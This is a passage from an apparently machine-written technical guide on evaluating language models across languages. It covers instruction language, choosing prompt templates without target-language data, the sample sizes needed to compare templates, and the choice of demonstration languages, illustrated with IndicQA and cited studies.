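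Zhang and colleagues found that English system prompts did slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question on average accuracy and on consistency, the share of questions that got the same answer in every language. Accuracy also varied significantly more between languages with English prompts. The choice affects only the Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi questions, because English questions get an English prompt either way. English prompts could therefore make those four languages look further behind English than they would with prompts of their own. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the loss marginal and see practical advantages in using English. Their result applies more directly to general system prompts than to task instructions that fix the form of the answer.

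*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) is the study with the widest coverage, with 101 languages, from English to Gothic and Hittite. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Before each pair, the evaluators used either no cue, an English cue ("The following is a sentence in German.") or the same cue in the language of the pair ("Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch.").

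Before the developers' instruction training, the largest models in each of six families averaged 84.0% with the native cue, 83.6% with the English cue and 81.9% without a cue. After instruction training, they averaged 80.6% with the native cue and 80.1% with the English cue. Differences of half a point are about as large as the sampling error that Chen and Jumelet estimate for a single average. The differences also vary by model, and the instruction-trained Gemma 4 did better with the English cue (79.8%) than with the native cue (78.1%).

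Chen and Jumelet report that native cues help low-resource languages most, and take this as support for prompting in the target language. But they measure the gain against having no cue, so it does not show that a native cue beats an English one in those languages. The cue is also much simpler than a real instruction, because it only names the language and doesn't specify a task.

Differences between developers may matter too. *Imperative Interference* (2026) translated 56 blocks of instructions into Mandarin, French and Spanish and tested them on four models, two trained mainly on English, one mainly on Chinese and one mainly on French. Translation did not hurt all four to a similar degree, as it should have if the dominance of English in training explained everything. Translated prompts can also differ from their originals in length. The French instructions had 30% more characters than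 the English ones, and the Mandarin ones had 57% fewer.

### What a mixed-language prompt tests

An English instruction may raise scores without giving a fair test of another language. Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that such a test is unfair because evaluators use English as an interface to get the model to perform, while claiming to measure how well it understands the target language.

One example of a mixed-language prompt comes from a news classification test in 205 languages. The prompt begins "The topic of the news", continues with a sentence in Turkish or another target language, and ends with "is" and an English topic word. Bilingual people do switch languages, but rarely like this. Another example is a multiple-choice exam for African languages, which has an English instruction around questions and options in the target language. The model has to follow the English instruction despite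 a grammatical error in it, cope with an unnatural switch of language and, for Amharic, move between two scripts. It has to do all this before its knowledge of the exam subject and the target language can help.

Poelman and de Lhoneux reject the defence that English instructions work like a programming language, which also tends to use English words. The keyword that starts a loop could be any string of letters and the program would run the same way, whereas small changes to an English prompt change a model's score. Older fine-tuned classifiers avoided this problem by choosing among numbered labels that were the same for every language, so they needed no English wording alongside the test sentence. Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that a mixed prompt measures how well a model understands English instructions interleaved with foreign text, and they recommend prompts in the target language or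 in natural mixed speech.

They accept that someone who needs a working system may have good reason to use English, since the system may not work at all otherwise. But their objection also applies to target-language instructions, which mix two skills, such as following directions in Hindi and reading a Hindi passage. The passage task in Enomoto and colleagues suggests that the first skill can fail when the second is intact. Some questions that were answered correctly under the English instruction got a reply of "no information" under the target-language one.

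Chen and Jumelet show how much an instruction can change a model's measured accuracy. They tested whether models could tell which of two sentences was grammatical, both by asking them in English and by comparing the probabilities they gave the sentences. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 chose correctly 57% of the time when asked and 79% by probability, while Gemma 4 scored 82% when asked and 76% by probability. Chen and Jumelet did not ask the question in the target languages, so it is unclear whether that would narrow the gap. The size and direction of the difference depend on the model, so an instruction in any language could change how models rank.

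The objection therefore limits what an evaluator can claim more than it decides which language to use. English instructions are defensible if the claim is that a model can read Hindi passages, because they remove an unrelated obstacle. They are not defensible if the claim is that the model will serve people who write only Hindi, since those users will not write instructions in English.

The objection is stronger when an evaluator compares languages, because the same English instruction may lower scores more in some languages than in others. A French question shares an alphabet and many words with the instruction, while an Amharic question shares neither, so part of the gap between French and Amharic scores may come from the prompt. Translating the instruction into Amharic does not answer the objection, because the demonstrations in zero-shot cross-lingual prompting are in English and the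 prompt would then change language twice.

### What to do without target-language data

English is a sensible default for the instruction, particularly with small models and tasks that require an exact answer format. The instruction should name the language of the answer, since English wording makes replies in the wrong language somewhat more likely. Label words should be in the same language as the instruction, or the evaluator can replace them with letters or numbers.

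A raw machine translation of the English instruction is the weakest choice. It did worst on three of the four tasks that Enomoto and colleagues tested, and an evaluator without a reader of the language cannot check what the translation lost. If a speaker is available, they should write the instruction from a list of what it has to convey instead of translating the English sentence by sentence. This takes much less time than writing demonstrations because each language needs only one instruction.

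An evaluator who has two instructions should run both on every language and report both scores. Keeping only the higher score for each language would tune the prompt on the test questions and favour languages where the two scores happened to differ most. The evaluator should also state which language the model reasoned in, if any. If the two prompts differ in both the instruction and the language of reasoning, a third run with an English instruction and target-language reasoning shows which change made the difference.

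## Choosing the wording without target-language data

An evaluator who has settled on English instructions can still phrase them in many ways. In the Konark prompt, the evaluator could ask the model to "copy the answer" or to "find the shortest phrase that answers the question". The text could be called a "passage" or a "context", and questions without an answer could be marked "unanswerable" or "not in the text". Without Hindi development items to compare these versions on, most evaluators choose the wording using English data.

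### The usual procedure

Ahuja and colleagues chose MEGA's templates in four steps:

1. For each dataset, take the available English templates from PromptSource, a public database of prompts for existing datasets.
2. Run the model on the dataset's English development set with each template.
3. Keep the template with the highest score.
4. Use it on the test set in every language and with every prompting strategy.

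They did this separately for text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, then reused GPT-3.5-Turbo's templates for GPT-4 to save money. They thought choosing a template for each language would be better, but could not afford it at that scale.

Some evaluators also translate the template they have chosen. UniMoral is a set of moral dilemmas in six languages. According to *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), its developers tried several prompts on a small English subset, compared the results by hand, and translated the best ones into all six languages. The translation may lose something, as it did with the Japanese instruction that Enomoto and colleagues tested.

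IndicQA has no English portion, so an evaluator has to choose the prompt template on a separate English reading test, such as SQuAD. If every question in that test has an answer, the scores don't measure how well a template gets a model to reply "unanswerable".

The procedure assumes that the best wording in English is also the best in every other language. MEGA's version also assumes that one wording suits all three prompting strategies and that GPT-3.5-Turbo's best wording suits GPT-4. English data could still be useful if these assumptions are only roughly true, because an evaluator may only need a good template, not the best one.

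### The warning from fine-tuning

English development data had already caused problems in fine-tuning. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the multilingual model mBERT on English examples ten times, changing only the random seed. They saved copies of the model (checkpoints) at regular intervals and, following standard practice, kept the one with the highest English development accuracy from each run. They then tested the ten models in other languages on document classification (MLDoc) and XNLI.

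| Accuracy over ten runs | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc, English development set | 96.8 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| MLDoc, French test set | 63.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
| MLDoc, Japanese test set | 60.6 | 67.7 | 7.1 |
| XNLI, English development set | 81.9 | 82.8 | 0.9 |
| XNLI, French test set | 72.9 | 74.6 | 1.7 |
| XNLI, Thai test set | 51.0 | 55.3 | 4.3 |

The ten models scored almost the same in English, but one scored 15 points higher than another in French. Similarly, four papers had reported mBERT accuracies on MLDoc that were within one point of each other in English but up to 17 points apart in Japanese.

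Keung and colleagues also checked whether English accuracy moved in the same direction as target-language accuracy. They sampled pairs of checkpoints that differed by at least half a point on the target test set, and counted how often the checkpoint that did better on that test set also did better on the English development set. Chance agreement would be 50%. On MLDoc, the English scores agreed from 42% of the time (for Japanese) to 59% (for Spanish), while target-language development scores agreed at least 90% of the time. Agreement varied more on XNLI, with 88% for French and 35% for Turkish.

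They attribute the figures below 50% to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites something a model learned earlier. As mBERT kept training on English examples, it improved at the English task and lost some of its ability in Turkish.

"Don't Use English Dev" (Keung et al., 2020) recommends reporting an oracle score next to the usual one. To get this score, the developer still trains on English data but picks the checkpoint with a development set in the target language. The oracle score is an upper bound on what English training can achieve, and it is more reproducible because it avoids arbitrarily bad checkpoints. For Thai XNLI it was 57.3%, two points above the best of the ten runs that used English data to pick the checkpoint.

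An evaluator working with IndicQA cannot follow this advice because it requires Hindi development data, which are missing. Anyone who had those data would have little reason to borrow English examples.

Much of this does not apply to prompting. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so trying out English templates cannot make the model worse at Turkish. There are also no checkpoints to choose between and no training seeds. The 15-point French gap therefore does not estimate how much scores will differ between templates.

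Prompt templates that tie in English can still perform differently in other languages. If three templates score within a point of each other on English data, the evaluator has no basis for saying which one will work best in Hindi.

### Whether good English wordings are good elsewhere

Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) tested the assumption directly in *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification*. They used six multilingual models already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They paired each text with a statement such as "This text expresses joy" for each emotion, and chose the emotion whose statement the model rated most likely to follow from the text. They compared seven English wordings of the statement, including the emotion's name alone, a dictionary definition in place of the name, and versions that used synonyms or described what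 a person feels.

The largest of their three datasets has Facebook posts in 18 languages. They ranked the seven wordings in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.64 between languages, which means two languages typically agreed on which wording was better in about 17 of the 21 possible pairs. Tau was 0.90 and 0.62 on the other two datasets, but each covers only English and one other European language.

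English data were more useful for ruling out bad wordings than for finding the best one. The dictionary definition did worst in English and consistently did worst in the other languages. The bare emotion name was best for English posts but reached the top three in only 11 of the other 17 languages. The best approach overall was to average the results for six synonyms of each emotion.

These small classifiers had no demonstrations in the prompt, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.5, so the result may not hold for current chat models. It still suggests using English data to discard weak templates, but not relying on it to rank the good ones.

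Evidence from automatically optimised prompts supports the same conclusion. *SEO* (2025) describes a method in which one model repeatedly revises written advice for another model. The paper takes advice optimised for translating in one direction, such as German to English, and tests it on three other directions with Llama-2-7b. In most cases the borrowed advice beat the initial advice, and in a few it beat advice optimised for the direction being tested. It seems to have captured something general about translating. But beating the initial advice does not show that the borrowed advice was close to the best available.

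Zhang and colleagues optimised system prompts on five languages together instead of on English alone. They scored each candidate prompt on average accuracy, consistency between languages, and how evenly accuracy and answer length were spread across the languages. The search improved all of these measures by 5–10%. Requests to reason step by step tended to help, while instructions about role or style tended to hurt, sometimes because the model focused on the style at the expense of the question.

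They did not compare the result with a prompt optimised only on English, and they measured the gains in the same five languages, so it is unclear how much a sixth language would benefit. Still, an evaluator with development data in several languages has good reason to use all of them, because a wording that does well in English, Chinese and Hindi has passed a harder test than one that does well only in English. For IndicQA, the translated validation sets from Endait and colleagues would be closer to the target than SQuAD.

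### Whether a wording suits another model

Changing the model can change the ranking of prompts more than changing the language does. On the Facebook posts, the average tau across the six models that Bareiß and colleagues tested was 0.40, compared with 0.64 across languages. Most of the disagreement came from one model that had been fine-tuned very differently, and without it the average across models rises to 0.70.

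*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that different models had the same best single template on only about 30% of datasets, and the same worst one on about 43%. Picking a template at random gave the most stable results. These templates were for training data, so the findings apply only indirectly to prompts at test time. They still cast doubt on reusing one model's best template for another, as Ahuja and colleagues did with GPT-4.

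In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested four judge models in 27 languages with nine prompting strategies. The strategies included adding sample gradings, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the judge a role, and translating the grading instructions into the language of the text. Most of the texts were human-written references, so their quality stayed the same and any change in the grade came from the judge and its prompt.

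Translating the instructions had opposite effects on different judges. On a five-point scale, it raised the average grade Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 for Yoruba. Higher grades are not necessarily more accurate, but agreement with human ratings changed in the same directions. For translations involving African languages, translating the instructions raised Gemma's correlation with the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 and lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22.

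The judges also disagreed about which strategies produced the highest grades, especially in low-resource languages. For machine translation, the average rank correlation between judges was 0.46 in the four high-resource languages and 0.04 in the low-resource ones. For summaries, it was slightly negative in most groups of languages. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because most of the reference translations got nearly full marks, so the strategies had little room to differ. Also, native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions.

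Mehrabi and colleagues' results show that averaging over models can hide effects that cancel out, and that borrowed recommendations are least reliable for low-resource languages, where evaluators most often lack development data. However, the study measured how models grade, which is a different skill from answering questions, so it does not show that a template for IndicQA will behave in the same way.

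### Choosing on a few target-language items

An evaluator who distrusts English data might instead ask a speaker for a few dozen Hindi items and choose the template on those. Ahuja and colleagues chose the template separately for individual languages on the cause-and-effect test XCOPA, with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This raised accuracy in Haitian Creole but lowered it in Tamil. They suggest that the development set, with 100 items per language, was too small.

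Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that many "few-shot" results depended on large development sets that were not counted among the examples. They studied how well one can choose a prompt in a stricter setting, which they call "true few-shot", where the few examples in the prompt are also the only data for choosing it.

They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on recalling 41 types of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each type. To choose among the prompts with five examples, they used cross-validation. The model is given four of the examples and predicts the fifth, with each example left out in turn. They also tried a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it.

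The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and only slightly better than a random pick. With cross-validation, the largest model's chosen prompt was the best candidate 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The chosen prompt had about a 27% chance of scoring roughly 13 points below the average prompt. Using 40 examples instead of five made no consistent difference.

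These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But the main obstacle is the number of items, which a better model does not change.

### The arithmetic of a small development set

Suppose a template's true accuracy is 70%. On 100 items, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. A measured score anywhere between about 61% and 79% would be unsurprising.

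Comparing two templates on the same items is more precise than this suggests, because both tend to get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general, since they add precision at no extra cost. Only the items that one template gets right and the other gets wrong count towards the difference. Let $d$ be the share of such items and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. The number of items needed is approximately

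$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \, d}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

If two templates disagree on 20% of items and one is 2 points better, the better one might be the only one right on 11% of items and the other the only one right on 9%. Detecting that difference takes $7.85 \times 0.2 / 0.02^2$, or about 3,900 items. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630. Both figures would roughly double if each template ran on a separate set of items.

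Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest difference that a set of a given size can reliably detect. This is about 12 points with 100 items, as in XCOPA, about 2.5 points with XNLI's 2,490 English development items, and about 3 points with the 1,517 questions in IndicQA's smallest test set. Even someone who broke the rules by choosing a template on those IndicQA test questions could not reliably tell two good templates apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general sample-size formula and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

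A small set also tends to overstate the accuracy of the template that scores highest on it. Suppose ten templates are equally good and any two of them disagree on 20% of items. On 100 items, the highest score will be about 5 points above that template's true accuracy on average, purely by chance. On 2,490 items, the average overestimate is about one point.

Forty Hindi items are of little use for ranking templates. They are better used as demonstrations or to check that the model answers in Hindi and in the right format. Forty are enough for that check because a template that fails it will usually do so on most items.

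### Fixing several templates in advance

Since the evaluator cannot identify the best wording for Hindi, it is sensible to write or collect several English templates, run all of them on every language, and report how much the scores vary.

The templates should differ in choices that an evaluator might reasonably have made differently, such as the order of the instruction and the passage, the headings, and the reply for questions without an answer. The evaluator can then use English development data, or data from several languages, to remove templates that clearly fail. After that, the list should stay the same for every language and model. If the evaluator changes a template after seeing the Hindi scores, they have used the Hindi test set as a development set.

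Five templates are a reasonable number. Running them on all 18,579 IndicQA questions takes about 93,000 prompts per model. If that is too many, an evaluator could run one template on every question and the other four on a fixed random sample of questions in each language.

The main figure should be the average over the templates, because it depends less on a lucky choice. If scores in a language have a standard deviation of 4 points across templates, the average of five is typically about 1.8 points from the average over all such templates. The lowest and highest scores and the number of templates should appear next to the main figure. The standard deviation is more useful for comparing studies, because the gap between lowest and highest tends to grow as templates are added. A result might read "56.4 (standard deviation 2.9, range 52.1–59.8, five templates)".

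The highest score in that range is the closest available equivalent to the oracle score that Keung and colleagues recommended. It is an upper bound for those five templates and partly reflects luck, so it should not be the headline result. Some benchmarks do lead with best-template scores. *IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, does this for mathematics and XNLI-style questions and lists each model's best template in brackets. Listing the templates shows which one suits each model, but someone who uses one of those models with a different prompt should expect a lower score.

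A wide spread in scores between templates can come partly from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring, such as exact matching. When another model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and the models ranked more consistently. If one template does far worse than the others, the evaluator should read some of its outputs before concluding that the model is unreliable. Switching to a judge does not remove the problem in low-resource languages, though, because the judge needs a prompt too, and Mehrabi and colleagues found that its grades can depend heavily on how that prompt is set up.

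Evaluators should also publish the full text of every template they tried, including the ones they dropped, and say how they chose. Perez and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend counting development examples towards the total number of examples used. By that standard, a prompt with four English demonstrations and a template chosen on 2,490 English items has used 2,494 labelled examples, though it is still zero-shot in Hindi.

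## Choosing the language of the demonstrations

English is the usual pivot language because it has the most labelled data, but the method works with any language. The two solved items in the Konark prompt could be in Chinese or Telugu, with the English instruction and the Hindi question unchanged. Recent experiments suggest that English is often a mediocre choice for small models, although the gain from replacing it may be only a point or two.

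### Testing every pair of languages

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It uses 18 languages and seven parallel benchmarks, including XNLI, XCOPA, SIB-200 (topic classification) and MGSM (school mathematics problems). Each benchmark covers between 7 and 18 of the languages. Every language served in turn as the pivot (the language of the demonstrations) and as the target, so SIB-200 alone gave 324 combinations. The six models, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, had at most 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, with the same content in every pivot language.

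Demonstrations in the target language gave the highest score in only about 24% of cases, although evaluators commonly assume they work best. English demonstrations gave the lowest score in about 16%. On average, Thai, Telugu and Bengali were among the best demonstration languages, and English, Spanish, German and Italian were among the worst.

If the pivot made no difference, any given language would come first by chance in about 9% of cases and last in about 9%, because there were between 7 and 18 languages to choose from. English came last nearly twice as often as that, and the target language came first nearly three times as often. Some of the rankings are also noise, because SIB-200 has 204 test questions per language and MGSM has 250, so a lead of one or two questions can decide which pivot comes first.

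In all seven benchmarks, the answer is a letter, a label or a number, and the model never has to write in the target language. The results are therefore weak evidence about performance on a test like IndicQA, where a model also has to copy its answer in the right language.

### What the scores hide

Philippy and colleagues combined results from different models and benchmarks by converting them to z-scores. Write $a(s,t)$ for a model's score on one benchmark with demonstrations in language $s$ and questions in language $t$. The z-score is

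$$z(s,t) = \frac{a(s,t) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores on that benchmark. A z-score of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the model's average there. This puts an easy and a hard benchmark on the same scale, but it removes the accuracy points.

The main differences look small when converted back to benchmark points. Pivots with little text on the web beat well-resourced ones by 0.12 standard deviations, and pivots in non-Latin scripts beat Latin-script ones by 0.11. The widest gap, 0.18, was between low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts and high-resource languages in the Latin script. If a model's scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points, these gaps would be about 1.2, 1.1 and 1.8 points. The significance tests give very small p-values, but they treat thousands of scores as independent observations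 when all of them come from the same 18 languages and six models.

Philippy and colleagues also gave each language two scores. Its donor score is the average result on the other languages when it supplies the demonstrations. Its recipient score is the average result on its own questions when each of the other languages supplies the demonstrations. They found a correlation of −0.93 between the two scores and interpreted it as a sign that strong target languages make weak sources of demonstrations.

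Most of that correlation could come from the way the scores are defined. Suppose a model scores 90 on English questions, 70 on Hindi and 50 on Telugu, whatever language the demonstrations are in:

| Demonstrations in | English questions | Hindi questions | Telugu questions | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | left out | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Hindi | 90 | left out | 50 | 70 |
| Telugu | 90 | 70 | left out | 80 |

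Telugu looks like the best donor and English the worst, even though the pivot had no effect, because the donor score for English leaves out the easiest questions and the one for Telugu leaves out the hardest. With recipient scores of 90, 70 and 50, the correlation between donor and recipient scores is exactly −1. A fairer donor score would first subtract the average for each target language, so that it compared pivots only on the same questions.

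The count of cases where English came last does not have this flaw, because the pivots are ranked separately for each target. The comparisons by script and resource level avoid it only if they include the cases where a language was its own pivot.

Philippy and colleagues' check on stability has a similar weakness. They repeated the experiments for the three smallest models with a second random set of demonstrations, and the scores across language pairs correlated at 0.9 or more between the two runs. But English questions are easier than Telugu ones in both runs, which alone would produce a high correlation even if the ranking of the pivots changed.

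### What predicts a good pivot

Fine-tuned models usually transfer skills better between similar languages. Philippy and colleagues looked for the same effect in prompting, measuring similarity by syntax, family history, sound systems and a general set of features. For most combinations of model and benchmark, none of the four measures correlated strongly with the scores. On this evidence, an evaluator has no reason to expect Marathi demonstrations to suit Hindi questions just because the languages are related.

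Philippy and colleagues found that the similarity between languages' representations inside a model correlated with the scores much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, though the strength of the correlation varied with the model and task. They ran the same FLORES-200 sentences through each model in every language and averaged the last-layer vectors for each sentence. They then compared languages using centered kernel alignment, which is high when sentences that lie close together in one language also lie close together in the other.

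This correlation does not yet give a rule for choosing a pivot. If a model has learned a language well, it may represent that language much as it represents others and also answer questions in it more accurately. The correlation could therefore come partly from how well the model has learned the target language, which the evaluator cannot change. A useful test would compare pivots for a single target language to see whether the closest one gives the best score.

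Philippy and colleagues suggest that English examples might do badly because English text activates many overlapping patterns from training, which encourages a model to rely on habits specific to English. A less familiar language may force it to attend to the relation between question and answer in the examples. None of their experiments tests this conjecture. They also point out that the advantage of less familiar languages could shrink as models train on more text in them, and that a model may need some minimum understanding of a language to learn from examples in it.

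Some of the benefit seems to come simply from having any other language in the prompt. *Blessing of Multilinguality* put an unrelated sentence before each English demonstration and varied only the language of that sentence. French, Japanese or Chinese sentences gave better results than English ones in 44 of 54 comparisons, although only 20 of the 44 gains were statistically significant.

Part of the benefit may also come from the models giving more answers in a form that the scoring program can read. On XCOPA questions in low-resource languages, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 48% when the unrelated sentences were in English and 59% when they were in Japanese. Aya Expanse scored 23% and 33%, respectively. Guessing on XCOPA gives about 50%, so many of Aya's answers were probably in a form that the program did not count.

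### Larger models

Philippy and colleagues tested only small models, so their ranking of pivots may not hold for the models that most evaluators care about. *Blessing of Multilinguality* covers somewhat larger ones, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Besides comparing English, mixed and target-language demonstrations, it tests Chinese, Japanese, French and Italian as single pivots. Chinese did best, beating English on questions in low-resource languages in 17 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the finding that non-Latin scripts make better pivots, but it does not support the finding about low-resource pivots, because Chinese is a high-resource language.

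The language of the demonstrations made little difference for a stronger model. Kaneko, Aji and Baldwin (2025), in *Balanced Multi-Factor In-Context Learning for Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on mCSQA, whose common-sense questions in eight languages are not translations of one another. GPT-4 averaged 72.9% over the seven languages other than English with no examples, 73.0% with eight random English examples, and 73.2% with eight examples from a random mixture of languages that excluded the target. On TyDiQA, a reading test in 11 languages, scores with English examples and with the mixture differed by at most one point in each language.

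Neither study tested a low-resource language such as Telugu as the only pivot for a strong model. But a better pivot could help only a little when a model does about as well without demonstrations as with them. The strongest systems on Global PIQA, which averaged over 90% zero-shot, have even less to gain.

### Methods that choose or combine languages

An evaluator can mix pivot languages, as Winata, Wu and colleagues (2022) did in an early experiment, *Cross-lingual Few-Shot Learning on Unseen Languages*. They used NusaX, a set of parallel sentences in English, Indonesian and ten local languages of Indonesia, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. Eight of the local languages did not appear in the training data of the models they tested.

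With 30 demonstrations in the prompt, XGLM did best when they came from a random mixture of the other languages. Its average F1 score on the eight unseen languages was 50.0 with this mixture, compared with 37.9 when the demonstrations came from the three languages that had looked most promising in trials on the target's validation data. XGLM scored about 41 with mixtures of nearby or related languages, though these were not available for every target.

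The result reversed when Winata and colleagues fine-tuned another model, XLM-R, on the examples. The five most promising languages then scored 58.7 and the random mixture 51.8. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a ranking of languages from fine-tuning to prompting. Nearly all the languages in the mixture were from Indonesia, so it was less diverse than it sounds. XGLM is also now an old model.

Winata and colleagues also show that the choice of labels in borrowed demonstrations can affect a model's score. XGLM averaged about 50 on Indonesian questions with the English labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", but about 27 with Indonesian translations by native speakers.

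#### Balanced selection

Kaneko and colleagues choose examples one by one from a pool in several languages. For each test question, they give every candidate $j$ a score with three parts:

$$\text{score}_j = \alpha \, \text{meaning}_j + \beta \, \text{language}_j + \gamma \, \text{performance}_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1.$$

Each candidate demonstration gets a score with three parts. The first measures how close its meaning is to that of the test question, using a multilingual embedding model that turns sentences into vectors. The second measures how similar its language is to the test question's language in grammar, family and geography. The third is the probability the model assigns to the correct answers in the candidate's language. The eight candidates with the highest total scores go into the prompt.

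When the pool excluded the target language, this method averaged 75.2% with GPT-4 on the seven non-English languages of mCSQA, about two points more than random English examples. With eight random examples in the target language, GPT-4 scored 75.3%. BLOOMZ, an older open model, gained more from the method, but its score remained further below the one it reached with target-language examples. It scored 40.4% with English examples, 44.0% with balanced selection and 51.8% with examples in the target language.

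The weights are hard to choose without a development set. Kaneko and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that did best on each target language's development set. Using equal weights instead lowered GPT-4's score on mCSQA by 1.8 to 2.6 points, about as much as the method had gained over English examples. Weights tuned on other languages might do better, since the tuned weight for meaning was between 0.4 and 0.6 in every language.

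Removing the language-similarity part also lowered scores, which seems to conflict with Philippy and colleagues. But Kaneko and colleagues ran that test with the target language in the pool. A language is most similar to itself, so the similarity part favours target-language examples, and the drop may show only that such examples help.

#### Steering

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, keep the English demonstrations and change how the model represents them. They run matching English and target-language examples through the model and take the vectors at one of its layers. The average difference between the two languages is the steering vector:

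$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{target}} - h_i^{\text{English}}\right).$$

When the model reads a prompt, the method adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's internal vectors. The aim is to make the model process the English demonstrations as if they were in the target language, without changing its weights. In most cases, adding $\alpha v$ only at the English demonstrations worked best.

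With Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised average accuracy on MGSM from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.2% for target-language demonstrations. Steering also raised accuracy by about three points each on XNLI and a second set of arithmetic problems. Kirtane and Huang repeated the MGSM experiment with three random seeds and found an average gain of 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8.

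Some of the gain does not depend on the language. A random vector of the same length raised the MGSM score to 62.4%. Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and position for each language from 96 combinations, so even a random vector could raise the score a little by chance.

They also needed target-language data to compute the vectors and to choose these settings. They took it from the test benchmarks, after setting aside separate questions for the final score. This left 84 MGSM questions per language, so each question was worth 1.2 percentage points. When another mathematics dataset supplied the data instead, steering raised MGSM accuracy from 63.5% to 65.9%.

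Steering requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. A steered score also measures what the model could do with an intervention that users won't have.

| Way of choosing | Labelled target-language data | Other target-language text |
|---|---|---|
| English or another fixed pivot | none | none |
| Random mixture of languages | none | none |
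| Best languages found by trial (Winata and colleagues) | to compare the languages | none |
| Closeness inside the model (Philippy and colleagues) | none | translated sentences, such as FLORES-200 |
| Balanced selection (Kaneko and colleagues) | to set the weights | none |
| Steering (Kirtane and Huang) | to choose the settings | text that matches the English examples |

### Which pivot to use

English should usually remain the pivot for the main score, because most published scores use it and the evaluator can read the demonstrations. If the model is small, a second pivot or a mixture is also worth running and reporting. The evaluator should choose the second pivot before seeing any test scores and use it for every target language.

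TyDiQA could easily supply a second pivot for IndicQA. It has about 24,500 training questions in Telugu and 10,700 in Bengali, two of the stronger pivots in Philippy and colleagues. An evaluator could put Telugu demonstrations before the Hindi questions, although the instruction would have to make it even clearer that the answer should be in Hindi. Bengali and Telugu are also IndicQA languages, so each would need the other as its pivot to keep its score from being monolingual.

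### Choosing the items

Every target language should get the same demonstrations, since a lucky draw for Hindi and an unlucky one for Tamil would look like a difference between the languages. *Blessing of Multilinguality* describes a simple way to do this on parallel benchmarks. The evaluator draws a random list of demonstration numbers for each test question in advance and uses that list in every language.

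A short program can do this:

```python
import random

rng = random.Random(42)
lists = [rng.sample(range(pool_size), 4) for _ in range(n_questions)]
```

Because the seed is fixed at 42, anyone who runs the program with the same pool and software version gets the same lists. The evaluator should create the lists once, outside the loop over languages, because drawing again inside the loop would give each language different items.

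IndicQA's questions differ between languages, so matching them by number is less useful. Using the same English demonstrations for every question is simpler, and a person can check them. But an unlucky set then affects the entire score, whereas drawing new demonstrations for each question averages out much of the luck. With either approach, running three seeds shows how much the result depends on the draw.

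The demonstrations should also cover the possible answers. Winata and colleagues used equal numbers of examples for each label. About 29% of IndicQA's questions have no answer in the passage, so one unanswerable question among four demonstrations roughly matches that proportion.

Picking examples that resemble each test question can help, but mainly with base models. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared similar examples with random ones, all in the target language. On XNLI, similar examples raised the score of the base version of Llama 2 by 6.6 points and GPT-4's by 0.8. Across all their tasks, similar examples changed GPT-4's score by between −0.8 and +1.9 points. Similarity search can also make comparisons between languages less fair, because the embedding model may find worse matches in languages it represents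 poorly. Random selection avoids this problem.

### How many demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, using 0, 2, 4 or 8 on nine datasets in 56 languages. Where demonstrations helped, most of the gain came from the first two to four. Demonstrations helped more with reading tests and translation than with classification, where they sometimes lowered scores. On PAWS-X, four demonstrations raised Llama 2's accuracy by 2.3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 10.3 points in English.

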